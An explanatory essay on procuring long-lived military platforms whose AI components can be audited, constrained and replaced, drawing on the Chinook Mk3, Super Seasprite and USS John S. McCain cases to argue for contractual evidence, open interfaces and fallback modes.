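# Designing long-lived military platforms so that their AI can be audited, constrained or replaced

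## Why oversight has to outlast the AI it was designed for

A military platform is a ship, aircraft, vehicle or command system that carries equipment such as sensors, weapons, radios and computers. Armed forces buy platforms to last for decades and change the equipment inside them several times. Some of that equipment now contains AI components, each made up of a trained model and the software that feeds it data and acts on its output. These components identify objects in sensor data, help navigate uncrewed aircraft and sort information for commanders. Governments that field them want some control over what they do, so they test and inspect them, limit their use and keep the option to remove them. Much of this oversight depends on choices the buyer makes when ordering the platform, because the contract and the basic design determine what later officials can see and change. But the platform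 will still be in service long after the model first approved for it is gone.

### How long platforms, computers and models last

The B-52 bomber is the extreme case of a long-lived platform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, gives its history in *B-52 Bomber* (2026). The first aircraft entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years. The Air Force received the last one in 1962 and still has 76 of the 744. It is spending about $21 billion on 13 upgrade programmes, partly so that the bombers can fly through the 2050s, when the youngest will be about ninety years old.

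Warships have more ordinary service lives. The US Navy expected 35 years from USS Arleigh Burke, the first of its main class of destroyers, and later extended that to 40, according to Naval Surface Force Atlantic's *USS Arleigh Burke (DDG 51) Receives Service Life Extension* (2023). It then announced that twelve more of the class would serve beyond 35 years, by an average of four years each (*SECNAV Announces Service Life Extensions for 12 Destroyers*, 2024). The new Columbia-class submarines have a design life of 42 years, Army Recognition reports. GAO (2026) gives 2088 as the end date for the F-35 fighter programme, though not for any one aircraft. The Pentagon has yet to buy about two-thirds of its planned F-35 fleet, so many of the choices that matter for 2088 are still open.

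The computers on board are replaced much sooner than the ship itself. US destroyers and cruisers use Aegis, a combat system that connects radars, displays and weapons. McCall (2025), in *Delivering Resilient Warfighting Capability at the Speed of Relevance*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, describes a "notional 4-year interval" between generations of the commercial hardware in naval combat systems. Ships get new hardware less often than that. Under the plan set out in RAND's *Assessing Aegis Program Transition to an Open-Architecture Model* (2013), each ship would receive only every other upgrade, so its computers would be replaced about every eight years. McCall adds that one hardware generation, TI16, was more than eight years old by the time the Navy's programme for large uncrewed ships fielded its first equipment in 2023. That programme used a quicker contracting route and took newer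 hardware from design to delivery in ten months, so procurement seems to cause a good part of the usual delay. Shipyard schedules add to it, because work on cabinets and cabling usually has to wait until a ship is out of the fleet for maintenance. The Congressional Budget Office projects, in *Maintenance Delays for Conventional Navy Ships* (2025), that Aegis destroyers will spend an average of nine years in such maintenance.

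Software can change faster, at least according to current plans. In May 2026, Lockheed Martin, the main Aegis contractor, announced the start of combat-system updates and certifications every six months across the surface fleet (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The Navy has also asked industry about delivering new builds of submarine combat software every thirteen weeks, with AI decision aids among the additions, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Begins Search for Machine Learning Combat Assistants on Submarines*. The Navy does not expect to award that contract before July 2027.

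The figures for AI models are less precise. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware for decades, while the software and AI models on it need updating within days or weeks. In places it puts the figure for models at hours. These are claims about what defence will need and are not based on any navy's records. Even one new model a year is enough to show the problem.

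A ship that enters service in 2027 and serves for 40 years will go through 10 generations of hardware if its computers are replaced every 4 years, and 40 AI models if the model is replaced every year. If the ship receives only every other hardware generation, as in the Aegis plan, it will go through 5. A new model every six months would mean 80 models, and one every thirteen weeks would mean 160. Even with yearly replacement, a test report on the first model, a right to inspect that version's code, or a limit tuned to its known errors covers only one of the ship's 40 years.

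Each new model needs fresh tests, but making new oversight arrangements for each one is not enough, partly because military testing is slow. *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with Aegis Baseline 10 in June 2023 and expects to finish operational testing in fiscal year 2028. A model replaced every year would have turned over four or five times in between. A single model should take less time to test than Baseline 10, which is an entire combat system, but not necessarily less than a year. A more basic problem is that a navy cannot make new arrangements at all if it has no access to the model, nowhere to attach a limit and no way to take the model out. It can only ask the supplier to make them. The ability to inspect, limit and remove whatever model is aboard therefore has to last for forty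 years.

### Audit, constrain, replace

Auditing a component means examining its code, model, test evidence and logs well enough to judge its behaviour. Constraining it means limiting what it can do from outside the component, because a limit inside the model is lost when the model is removed. Replacing it means removing it and putting another into service without redesigning the platform.

A platform's design can let people audit, constrain or replace its AI, and it can allow any one of these without the other two. A destroyer might carry a target-recognition model that uses camera and radar data to label each nearby vessel as a warship, fishing boat, ferry or unknown.

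Suppose first that the Navy can audit the model but cannot constrain or replace it. It has the training data, the model, the test results and a log of every label. Its analysts discover that in fog the model labels fishing boats as attack craft. But the labels go straight to the weapons display, and the contractor built the model into the combat system's main program, so the Navy cannot remove it without rebuilding and retesting that program. The ship sails with the fault even though the analysts can describe it in detail.

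On a second ship, the contractor delivers the model as a sealed unit and keeps all the records. The Navy's own software sits between the unit and the weapons and blocks any engagement until an officer has confirmed the model's label using a second sensor. This constraint works whatever is inside the unit. But the Navy cannot find out how often the model is wrong, and only one company can supply a replacement that fits.

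A third ship has open interfaces and three companies offering models for it, so technicians can swap models in an afternoon. However, every contract forbids inspection, and the model's output goes to the weapons display without being checked or limited. After an accident, the Navy can replace the model responsible, but it cannot tell whether the new one is better until another accident happens.

The abilities to audit, constrain and replace a platform's AI are each more useful when combined with the others. For instance, it is far easier for the Navy to act on an audit that finds a problem if it can constrain the AI while it looks for a replacement.

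### What is different about a trained model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. One line might classify any contact approaching the ship low and above a set speed as a possible missile. A reviewer can read that line, disagree with it, and know how the program will treat every contact it covers. A trained model has no such line, because its developers supply a large number of labelled examples instead, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's labels match those in the examples. The code that runs the finished model is mostly arithmetic on those numbers and can be identical in a good model and a bad one, so a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the model will correctly label a ferry at dusk.

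An auditor needs the training data, the test results and the logs as well as the source code, and a contract that grants access to "the software" may leave out most of this material. A supplier can retrain a model and alter its behaviour throughout without changing the code, so a rule that requires review whenever the code changes would miss the alteration. Training also makes certification difficult. Sofia and colleagues point out that existing safety frameworks assume deterministic systems, whose responses engineers can specify in advance, and provide no settled way to reason about behaviour that comes from training.

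A model's performance can also change while the model itself stays the same. Tests measure performance in certain waters, with certain sensors, against certain kinds of vessel. The error rate can change when the ship deploys somewhere else, the local fishing fleet buys new boats, or an opponent repaints its hulls to fool the camera. Sofia and colleagues warn that such differences between field and test conditions can undermine a safety case that rests on testing alone. Approving one model and freezing it for the life of the ship is therefore not a sound alternative to the forty models, because a model frozen in 2027 would still be labelling vessels in 2066, under conditions that its tests may not have covered.

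*Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (Serban and Visser, 2021) examines how engineers cope with machine-learning components, drawing on a review of 42 articles, interviews with 10 practitioners from fields such as transport, medicine and robotics, and a survey of 48 software architects. It found that machine learning brings new difficulties, including the need for continuous retraining, but that older ones, such as parts of a system depending too closely on one another, still play an important role. The evidence is five years old and comes largely from civilian work, but because the older difficulties persist, a military programme with no machine learning in it can still show how a buyer loses control of a component.

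### Interfaces and vendor lock

An interface is the defined connection through which two components exchange data or commands. For the recognition model, it would specify the image format, how many images arrive each second, which labels the model may return, and how quickly it must return them. As long as both components follow the interface, engineers can change either one without rebuilding the other.

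Many older naval systems lack such divisions. McCall describes combat systems that grew over decades as single large programs, in which the parts call on each other directly and share the same memory. Changing one feature can mean recompiling and retesting the whole program. One reason for this design is that parts sharing memory communicate quickly. McCall acknowledges that splitting a program into separate services adds delay and leaves more pieces to manage and secure. On a ship that may have seconds to respond to a missile, that delay is a serious objection to dividing a system everywhere. The case for a division is strongest around the parts that will change most often, which on these timescales are the models.

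The interface is also a convenient place to exercise the other two powers. A recorder there can log everything that goes into the model and comes out of it, and a separate piece of software can block outputs that exceed a limit. Neither requires knowledge of how the model works. But interfaces also become outdated. One that carries only still images will be of little use to a later model that works from video, so somebody has to own the specification and keep revising it. If only the original contractor can read or change the specification, even a well-engineered interface may shut out every competitor, which is one reason US law now requires modular designs with published interfaces where practicable.

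Vendor lock is dependence on one supplier because changing to another costs too much or takes too long. The B-52 shows how long a relationship with a supplier can last. Boeing designed the aircraft and, some seventy years after it entered service, is the prime contractor for nearly all of the 13 upgrade programmes that GAO examined. GAO does not call this vendor lock, and a company's long experience with an aircraft is a fair reason to hire it. One of the smaller programmes is to replace the display for the aircraft's targeting pod, which is no longer sold. The Air Force lacks the drawings and specifications a manufacturer would need to make a replacement, so it is buying them as a technical data package. For other B-52 parts, supply managers have sometimes found that the original manufacturer no longer exists. Obsolescence management is the discipline of planning for such losses.

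The buyer can depend even more on the supplier when the system is a trained model, because the supplier may hold the training data, the retraining tools and the test sets used to check whether a new version is any good. A competitor with full access to the interface would still have to assemble all of these again. Lock-in also makes the AI harder to audit or constrain, since a supplier the buyer cannot leave is well placed to refuse an audit or charge heavily for fitting a limit.

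### Approval for safety and approval for security

Officials must approve a new model for safety and security before it can go aboard, even if it fits the interface and comes from a willing supplier. For safety, they use hazard analyses, trials and error rates to judge whether the model could cause harm through its own faults or mistakes. For security, they use scans for known flaws, attempted intrusions and checks on where the code came from to judge whether an adversary could break into the model, alter it, steal from it or shut it down.

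A component can pass a test of security and fail a test of accuracy, or the reverse. A model that arrives encrypted, from a trusted source and with no known security flaw, may still label ferries as warships. Another may identify ferries very reliably but depend on a software library that any competent attacker can exploit. If an enemy repaints a hull to fool the model, the failure is hard to classify as either kind, because the enemy has caused the error without breaking into anything.

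The two kinds of evidence can also arrive at different times. In March 2025, DOT&E published an early assessment of one Aegis software version's performance and reliability, and found it not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability concerns. The office left testing of the same version's resistance to cyberattack for fiscal year 2026. Test findings inform approvals but are not approvals themselves. Still, these show that a ship can carry software for months with only one of the two kinds of evidence available.

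The need for quick fixes conflicts with the need for safety approval. A security flaw may need closing within days, and Sofia and colleagues argue that crews must be able to fix such flaws in the field without sending the platform back to a depot. Yet each fix changes the component that safety officials examined, so they may have to examine it again. A ship that goes through forty models and ten generations of computers will need a great deal of this renewed approval, known as recertification. Officials cannot recertify a component without evidence about it, and the purchase contract largely determines whether the supplier must provide that evidence.

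## Two helicopter fleets that could not be certified: Chinook Mk3 and Super Seasprite

In the 1990s Britain and Australia each ordered helicopters with new cockpit electronics, and years after delivery neither country could show that its aircraft were safe enough to use as planned. Neither type carried AI. Programmers had written the software line by line, which should make it easier to examine than a trained model, but officials still could not approve it, partly because the purchase contracts had not required the evidence officials needed.

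### Eight Chinooks in storage

Boeing's Chinook is a large transport helicopter. In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered 14 of them and decided that eight should be a special-forces version, the Mk3, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament.

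During the work, the displays for the weather radar and other new systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford one. It chose a hybrid, used in no other Chinook, that kept some of the analogue cockpit and added digital systems and displays.

A British military aircraft cannot enter service until officials judge it airworthy, meaning safe to fly in its intended role. The hybrid cockpit depended on software, so they needed evidence that the software was sound. This evidence usually came from analysing the code and its documentation against UK defence standards, but the contract did not require that analysis. The ministry had instead expected the Dutch avionics (electronic systems) to support the British safety case, because the Mk3's systems and displays were based on the Dutch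 ones. That argument failed because the hybrid was a different configuration.

The contract also did not give the ministry easy access to the source code, so it could not simply commission the analysis itself. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the auditors' work, mostly blamed this omission. Its chairman called the decision to buy without securing access "appalling", according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009).

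Boeing had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it. The auditors found that the ministry could not release them for service because it lacked the evidence to show that their cockpit software was sound. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) attributed the restrictions on them to the software's "unreliability", but nobody had shown that the software was faulty.

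The Mk3s could fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could steer by looking outside instead of relying on the flight displays. These limits dealt with the doubt about the software, because a wrong reading matters much less to a pilot who doesn't need the instrument. They also left the helicopters fit only for limited flight trials.

By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had indicated that it would allow access to some software data. The National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the techniques for confirming that a design is robust. This qualifies the committee's account, since access to the code was necessary but might not have been enough when the developers had not written it with such analysis in mind.

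The contract had other gaps besides the software. The ministry had listed 100 essential elements for the helicopters, and the contract delivered 55. Some of the other 45 depended on immature technology. For most of them, the ministry could find no record of why it had not contracted for them, although lack of money seems to have played a large part.

### Going back to an older standard

After examining twelve options, the ministry chose the Fix to Field project in June 2004, which would make the Mk3s both airworthy and able to carry out special operations. The first priced proposal was unaffordable, and negotiations to reduce it took longer than planned. The helicopters stayed in storage. Then Britain decided to send more troops to Afghanistan, and in March 2007 the ministry gave up on Fix to Field. Under a new project, Reversion, it would convert the eight aircraft to a standard similar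 to that of its older Chinooks. It did not ask Boeing about cost or timing before deciding, and the estimate later rose by 70 per cent.

The National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*, a notice on its 2008 investigation, puts the total cost from purchase to the end of the conversion at about £422 million, which is £163 million more than the original estimate, for less capable aircraft. Slow decisions and changing military needs contributed to the increase, as did the missing software evidence. According to the notice, however, the Mk3s had not flown on operations because their software failed to meet UK airworthiness standards, while other Chinooks from the same order had been in use since delivery.

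Those other aircraft also gave the ministry a cockpit to go back to, one that officials had already approved and crews already knew. For a platform with an AI component, the nearest equivalent is a fallback mode, a tested way of operating with the component switched off. The ministry had not prepared the Mk3s for a change of cockpit, and in 2009 it still did not expect the converted aircraft to add to its fleet in Afghanistan until 2010.

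Grounding the Mk3s left troops facing other risks for years. The ministry fitted some older Chinooks with night-flying equipment that made them harder to fly, and officials judged its use a key risk to airworthiness. The committee also found that the shortage of helicopters led troops to make more dangerous journeys by road. Refusing to approve a doubtful system is often right, but the alternative can also be dangerous.

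### The Super Seasprite

The Seasprite is a small naval helicopter that the American company Kaman designed in the 1960s. In June 1997 Australia ordered eleven Super Seasprites from Kaman to fly from its Anzac-class frigates. To save money, Kaman would rebuild used US Navy airframes and fit them with new equipment. The plan centred on an Integrated Tactical Avionics System, which would combine navigation, weapons, communications and sensors so that two people could do the work of a crew of three. The final version of this system was to connect to the automatic flight control system, which had its own upgraded computer. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Super Seasprite*, published in June 2009, concluded that defence officials had not fully understood the risks of either development when they chose the aircraft.

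The avionics system was in trouble within five months of the contract being signed. In early 2003 the two sides changed the contract so that Australia could provisionally accept helicopters with only the first build of the software, while work on the rest of the software continued. Australia accepted nine on these terms between October 2003 and June 2005, all with known defects. It never accepted the other two, and no Super Seasprite reached the full standard.

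The fault that grounded the fleet was in the automatic flight control system, which uses actuators to move the helicopter's controls. In a "hard-over", an actuator runs to the end of its range and stays there without a command from the pilot, and the helicopter swings off its path. The auditors identified two main causes. The system coped badly with corrupt data from other equipment, such as the air data computer, and its developers had not designed the software as flight-critical. The new digital computer worked within an older design approach, "pilot in the loop", in which designers expected the pilot to correct any malfunction.

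The first hard-over happened within two months of the Navy getting its permit to fly. The nose dropped rapidly and the flight control system did not disengage. According to a draft technical report from April 2004, relying on the pilot was inadequate in critical flight conditions. The type certificate, the formal approval of the aircraft's design, was issued in December 2004 with a ban on operating from ships and on deliberately flying in conditions that required instruments. A hard-over above a ship's deck could send the helicopter into the hangar before the crew could be expected to react, according to a 2005 review.

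Another hard-over followed in March 2006. By then there had been four in about 1,600 flying hours, not counting those that test crews had caused on purpose. The design specification allowed one potentially catastrophic failure per million hours. Officials could not calculate a credible rate for the Seasprite, so they used a default of one per 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the specified rate if every hard-over is treated as potentially catastrophic. Kaman pointed out that the system could move the actuators through only part of their travel, but that had not prevented the sudden dive in 2003.

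The Navy stopped flying the helicopters that month, and in May 2006 the airworthiness authority withdrew the type certificate. A year later the government announced that it would continue the project, "much to the surprise of many", according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Kaman SH-2G(A) Super Seasprite*. A new government cancelled it in March 2008. Australia had spent A$953 million on the project itself and more than A$1.4 billion including missiles, support and other related costs.

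The auditors would not attribute the cancellation to any one cause. They also described underestimated costs, a shortage of qualified staff and a cockpit too cramped for some of the aircrew. But one problem closely resembles the British one. Australian officials certified the flight control software against DO-178B, an international standard for aircraft software that the contract did not mention, although it already existed when Australia signed. Kaman told the auditors that this omission was the most significant factor and had made it impossible to put the helicopter into service.

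In its reply to the audit, Kaman maintained that everything it delivered complied with the contract, that the helicopter had the safety and reliability of the earlier Seasprites, and that it had finished the remaining development work on its own initiative after the cancellation. It also said it looked forward to finding other customers. Kaman's claim about the contract is compatible with much of the audit, because Australia could receive what it had ordered and still be unable to certify it.

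### The same helicopters in New Zealand

In 2013, New Zealand agreed to buy ten of the former Australian Seasprites from Kaman, eight to fly and two for spares. It had flown an earlier model since the late 1990s. The project cost NZ$242 million, including missiles and a simulator. A government statement in DefenceTalk's *NZ Seasprite helicopter project approved* explains why New Zealand thought it could use aircraft that Australia had rejected. Australia had wanted a crew of two and a computer that could fly the helicopter with "no hands" on the controls, whereas New Zealand would use a crew of three and its pilots would keep hold of the controls at all times. The statement also says that Kaman had resolved the other technical issues. Australian Aviation's *NZ acquires Seasprites originally ordered by Australia* adds that the flight control system had changed.

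New Zealand also gathered evidence before it signed. Its defence ministry spent two years examining the project and commissioned an independent study from Marinvent, a Canadian airworthiness company. Marinvent's evaluation included flight trials, and New Zealand's own crews made several evaluation flights.

New Zealand's navy received its first three SH-2G(I) Seasprites in March 2015 (Shephard Media, *New Zealand receives Seasprite SH-2G(I) helicopter*). A decade later the government chose the American Seahawk to replace the Seasprites (New Zealand Ministry of Defence, *Maritime Helicopter Replacement*), and in October 2026 it signed an agreement to buy five (Australian Aviation, *New Zealand to purchase 5 MH-60R Seahawk helicopters from US*, 2026).

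The New Zealand purchase is good evidence that the Seasprite could be fixed. It doesn't show which fix mattered, because the crew, the flying procedure and the flight control system all changed. The account of those changes also comes from a government defending its purchase. Still, one of the changes was to use the automation for less, which needed no new software.

### Why the evidence has to be in the contract

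Both countries tried to get the missing evidence after signing. In March 2001 Australian officials learned that if the flight control computer could not meet the certifiers' requirements, an engineering change would cost roughly A$1 million to A$2 million, but they never ordered it. A later estimate put the cost of redeveloping the system to meet the identified standards at around A$50 million. The redevelopment was a bigger job than the earlier change, so delay doesn't explain the whole difference, but it gives an idea of how expensive an early omission can become.

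Before signing a contract, a buyer can compare suppliers and reject those that will not provide evidence, but afterwards it usually has only one supplier to negotiate with. A right to evidence is also of little use if the buyer keeps paying without it. Australia's contract allowed it to withhold all payments if Kaman missed a critical milestone, but officials weakened its position further by paying in full or in part for incomplete milestones, or by relaxing them. In March 2003 the project office told Kaman that the flight control software needed a higher level of safety assurance, a month after officials had approved the change that let Kaman start delivering interim aircraft.

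Some evidence is also hard to produce later, however much the buyer spends. Developers who follow DO-178B link each requirement to its code and tests as they write the software. Reconstructing those links years later means repeating much of the work, perhaps without the people who understood it. The buyer has to keep its own records as well. In 2006 inspectors found that Australia's records of which requirements the Seasprite met were poor and sometimes contradictory, and such weaknesses hampered the later attempt to recertify it.

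The same applies to training an AI model. A supplier can easily save an exact copy of the data and settings on the day it trains the model. Two years later, it may have changed the data, lost the licence to some of it or closed the project. If a navy asks for the training data only after an accident, it may find that nobody knows what the model was trained on.

The supplier that signed the contract may not be the one that holds the evidence. For the Chinook, an avionics contractor eventually offered some of the software data. Australia's defence buyers had little contractual power over the subcontractors developing the Seasprite's avionics. A shipbuilder might obtain a recognition model from a combat-system company that had licensed it from a third firm. Each of those agreements would then have to include the navy's right to inspect the model.

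Demanding everything at the start has drawbacks. Suppliers treat code and training data as trade secrets, and some will charge heavily or decline to bid. Foreign governments may restrict what suppliers can hand over. A buyer could also pay for a large archive and never use it.

The committee had recommended making access to software a clear requirement in any contract. In the British government's reply, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), the ministry accepted this only in part. It undertook not to place a contract until it had a way to access essential source code or had identified an appropriate alternative way to assure safety, and it would count a refusal of access against a bidder. The ministry's version seems the better rule, given the auditors' doubts about whether anyone could analyse the Chinook code. The buyer needs enough evidence to reach a judgement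 by a method that works, and can test the method on a sample of the supplier's software before signing.

The contract for a platform that will carry forty models also has to cover evidence that does not yet exist. Australia's contract specified the Navy's 1997 airworthiness rules, but the armed forces adopted a new system in 1998. Officials chose to manage the difference themselves instead of amending the contract, which moved much of the certification risk from Kaman to the government. A contract signed in 2027 cannot list every test an auditor will want in 2050, so it can instead require fresh evidence with each new model, to the standard in force at the time, and set out how the two sides will agree the price.

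### What an auditor of a trained model needs

A buyer that had learned only the committee's lesson from the Chinook might ask for "access to the source code" of a warship's recognition model. The supplier could hand over all the code and the auditor could still learn very little about the trained model's behaviour, which comes mostly from its training, not its code.

The source code is still worth auditing because it determines how images reach the model, what happens when a camera fails and which outputs go to the weapons display. The Seasprite's hard-overs came partly from software that handled corrupt data badly, and a system built around a recognition model could mishandle data from a broken sensor in the same way. Reviewers can find such faults by reading ordinary code.

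To judge the model itself, an auditor needs a working copy, together with the software that prepares its inputs, on a computer the buyer controls. The navy can then run its own tests instead of relying on the supplier's summary. The lower the failure rate it wants to confirm, the longer it must test. If failures happen at a constant average rate of one in *N* hours, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*N*), which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about three times *N*. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million hours, testers would therefore need about three million hours without a failure. Eleven helicopters each flying 500 hours a year would take about 545 years to reach that total. Even if the Seasprites had flown their 1,600 hours without a hard-over, the navy could have claimed with the same confidence only that hard-overs happened less than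 once in about 530 hours.

For ordinary aircraft software, this is a good reason to examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the program as well as how it performs. Such an examination reveals less about a trained model, because no lines of code correspond to the requirement "recognise a ferry in fog". Auditors have to rely more on testing, which supports only modest claims. If the model correctly labels 3,000 independent images of ferries in fog, the navy can be fairly confident that the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 such images wrong, but it has learned little about how the model handles trawlers at night. Frames from a single video of one ferry are not independent, so 3,000 of them come closer to a single test.

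The test images must also be new to the model. If the supplier used them in training, a perfect score may show only that the model has memorised them. The auditor therefore needs either the training data, to check for overlap, or a private set of test images the supplier has never seen. A private set is easier to obtain and protects the supplier's secrets, but the training data can help explain a failure as well as detect it. If the model confuses fishing boats with attack craft in fog, for example, the auditor could check how many images of fishing boats in fog it was trained on and whether any were mislabelled.

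The auditor also needs a record of which data and settings produced each version. Without one, nobody can be sure that the model on the ship is the one that passed the tests.

Finally, an auditor needs logs recorded in service, so the recording equipment has to be installed before anything goes wrong. The Seasprite's navigation system sometimes drifted, which contributed to the ban on flying in cloud. Kaman needed recordings of the drift to help fix it, but the Navy stopped flying the helicopters before officials had arranged to make any, and the fault remained when the project ended. For a recognition model, a useful log would hold the sensor data as well as the label, because an auditor cannot tell whether "fishing boat" was right without the image.

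The case for buying evidence early is therefore stronger for a trained model than it was for the Chinook, because there is more to collect and much of it is easily lost. But the evidence proves less. A navy might obtain all of it and still be unable to show that the model is reliable enough for a particular job, just as the ministry might have obtained the Chinook's code and found it hard to analyse. The navy would then have to give the model a less critical job or limit what it can do.

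### New automation on an old design

The Seasprite also had a problem that better paperwork would not have solved. Its flight control system relied on the pilot to notice a malfunction and correct it in time. Australia then asked for a helicopter that two people could operate instead of three and, by New Zealand's account, that could fly without hands on the controls. The system would still rely on the pilot to intervene, even though the pilot would have more to do and could let go of the controls.

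When officials recommended the first flight permit in 2003, nobody had fully tested whether a pilot with a heavy workload could keep the helicopter safe after the system failed. The cramped cockpit also made recovery harder. Crew size matters after a fault because somebody has to notice it and take over. The Australian auditors do not say that the smaller crew caused any of the hard-overs, and bad air data would have been just as bad with three people on board.

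This lesson applies almost unchanged to a trained model, because it concerns the people around the software. Suppose operators on an older destroyer identify nearby vessels from radar and camera pictures. The navy adds a recognition model and, because the model usually performs well, removes one operator from each watch. The safety case may still assume somebody will catch the model's wrong labels. To check that assumption, the navy could feed wrong labels into an exercise and measure how many the smaller watch notices and how quickly. It would need to repeat the exercise whenever the model changes, since a new model will make different mistakes.

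The operators may have a harder task than the Seasprite's pilots, who could feel the nose drop. A ferry wrongly labelled as a warship looks the same on the display as a correctly labelled warship.

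## A refit that weakened the crew's control: USS John S. McCain

The Seasprite was meant to fly with two people instead of three, and the US Navy also wanted smaller crews on its warships. Between 2001 and 2004 it changed its watch practices so that fewer sailors could run a ship, and it bought automated bridge equipment to help them. In August 2017 USS John S. McCain, a destroyer with a refitted bridge, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. The bridge equipment contained no AI. The steering worked throughout, but the crew believed they had lost it because control had moved to another station without anyone noticing.

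### A touch-screen bridge on a 1994 ship

The McCain entered service in 1994, but its steering and propulsion controls dated from 2016, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean inquiry. These controls were part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which added touch screens and electronic controls to the ship's existing consoles. The helmsman still had a wheel, but sailors set engine power on a screen instead of with physical throttles.

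According to the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the design dated from a period of smaller crews, when the Navy wanted a bridge that three people could run. The Navy returned to its earlier crewing practices in 2013, but the new system's documents and training still assumed the smaller team.

Sailors could steer from five stations. Normally one sailor at the helm controlled both steering and speed. In difficult waters, a second sailor at the "lee helm", beside the helm, took over speed. A station called aft steering was for emergencies.

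The rules for moving control between stations depended on the steering mode. In computer-assisted mode, steering orders passed through a computer and the system had a safeguard against accidental transfers. In backup manual mode, orders from the wheel travelled through analogue circuits, and any station could take control without the agreement of the station that had it. Soule's analysis of the American accident report describes backup manual as the McCain's typical mode, but the Singaporean investigators say the ship used computer-assisted mode most often. The captain ordered backup manual at 4.36 on the morning of the collision.

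### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) include a timeline accurate to the second. Before dawn on 21 August, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait at 20 knots and overtaking slower ships, including the tanker Alnic MC. The helmsman was holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter a current. At about 5.19 the captain saw him struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time, and ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles.

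At 5:20:39 control of the steering passed to the lee helm as well. In findings reprinted by the boating publication PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that somebody had transferred it by mistake, probably at the lee helm. The transfer centred the rudder, which removed the correction for the current, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, and he reported a loss of steering. The tanker was then about 580 yards away.

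The ship had two propeller shafts, and the crew normally kept their throttles "ganged", so that moving one moved both. The Singaporean investigators found that handing propulsion to the lee helm had released this link, and that the sailor taking over had to restore it by hand. He did not realise this. When the captain ordered a reduction to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. For more than a minute the right shaft kept driving the ship at its old speed, which made the left turn sharper. The second-in-command saw that the ship was slowing less than expected, but nobody on the bridge understood why.

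Sailors had meanwhile gone to aft steering, although the ship had no complete list of who should go there in an emergency. They took control at 5:23:01, the helm took it back 15 seconds later, and aft steering took it again 11 seconds after that. The aft helmsman had not checked the rudder, and his console was set to 33 degrees left rudder, which would turn the ship towards the tanker. The Singaporean investigators attribute that setting to a steering test just carried out there. By 5:23:44 the crew had almost stopped the turn. Fourteen seconds later the Alnic's bow struck the McCain's left side.

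The ten sailors who died had all been in one sleeping compartment, and another 48 were injured. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* puts the damage at more than $223 million and reports that the ship did not return to operation until June 2020.

The ship's control console had an emergency override button. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision.

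### The captain, the training and the design

The Navy's collision report blamed much of the accident on the captain's judgement. Three of his officers had recommended bringing a larger and more specialised team to the bridge before the ship entered the strait, but he scheduled the team for 6.00, about 40 minutes after entry. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team in time. He also rearranged the controls while the ship was close to others, without discussing the change beforehand. Neither ship sounded the five short blasts that international rules prescribe as a warning.

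The same report described serious gaps in training. Several sailors who handled the steering were on temporary assignment from USS Antietam, a cruiser with a significantly different steering system. The senior officer responsible for training standards on the McCain did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identified the probable cause as the Navy's ineffective oversight of the destroyer, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The Board also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and that the bridge team, especially the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued.

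The Navy's broader review covered four accidents that year and put poor seamanship first among its findings. It linked none of them to equipment in bad repair, but its chapter on bridge equipment criticises the design as strongly as the NTSB did. Most of the sailors the review team interviewed worked the throttles with a trackball and buttons because they considered the touch screen unusable. Eight of the first 12 ships fitted with an earlier version of the system reported intermittent loss of throttle control when changing speed quickly, and the Navy took nine months to resolve the problem across the fleet. The Navy's specialists in designing equipment around its users told the team that they had not taken part in specific reviews of the modernised bridges.

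These accounts are largely compatible. The captain's decisions left the crew little time and room, while the design and training limited what they could do in the three minutes they had. A more cautious captain might well have avoided this collision, but other destroyers would still have had the same controls. gCaptain, a maritime news site, reports that the system had operated for years without a major incident, which is a reason not to blame the design alone. But an accidental transfer of steering in open water would probably cause a few seconds of confusion and no damage, so the lack of earlier collisions is only weak evidence that the design was safe.

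### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after sailors had overwhelmingly said they preferred them (reprinted in Professional Mariner as *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*). Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019) put the number of ships at about 60. In the same programme, a reporter recalled an admiral explaining that the Navy had fitted touch screens "because we could".

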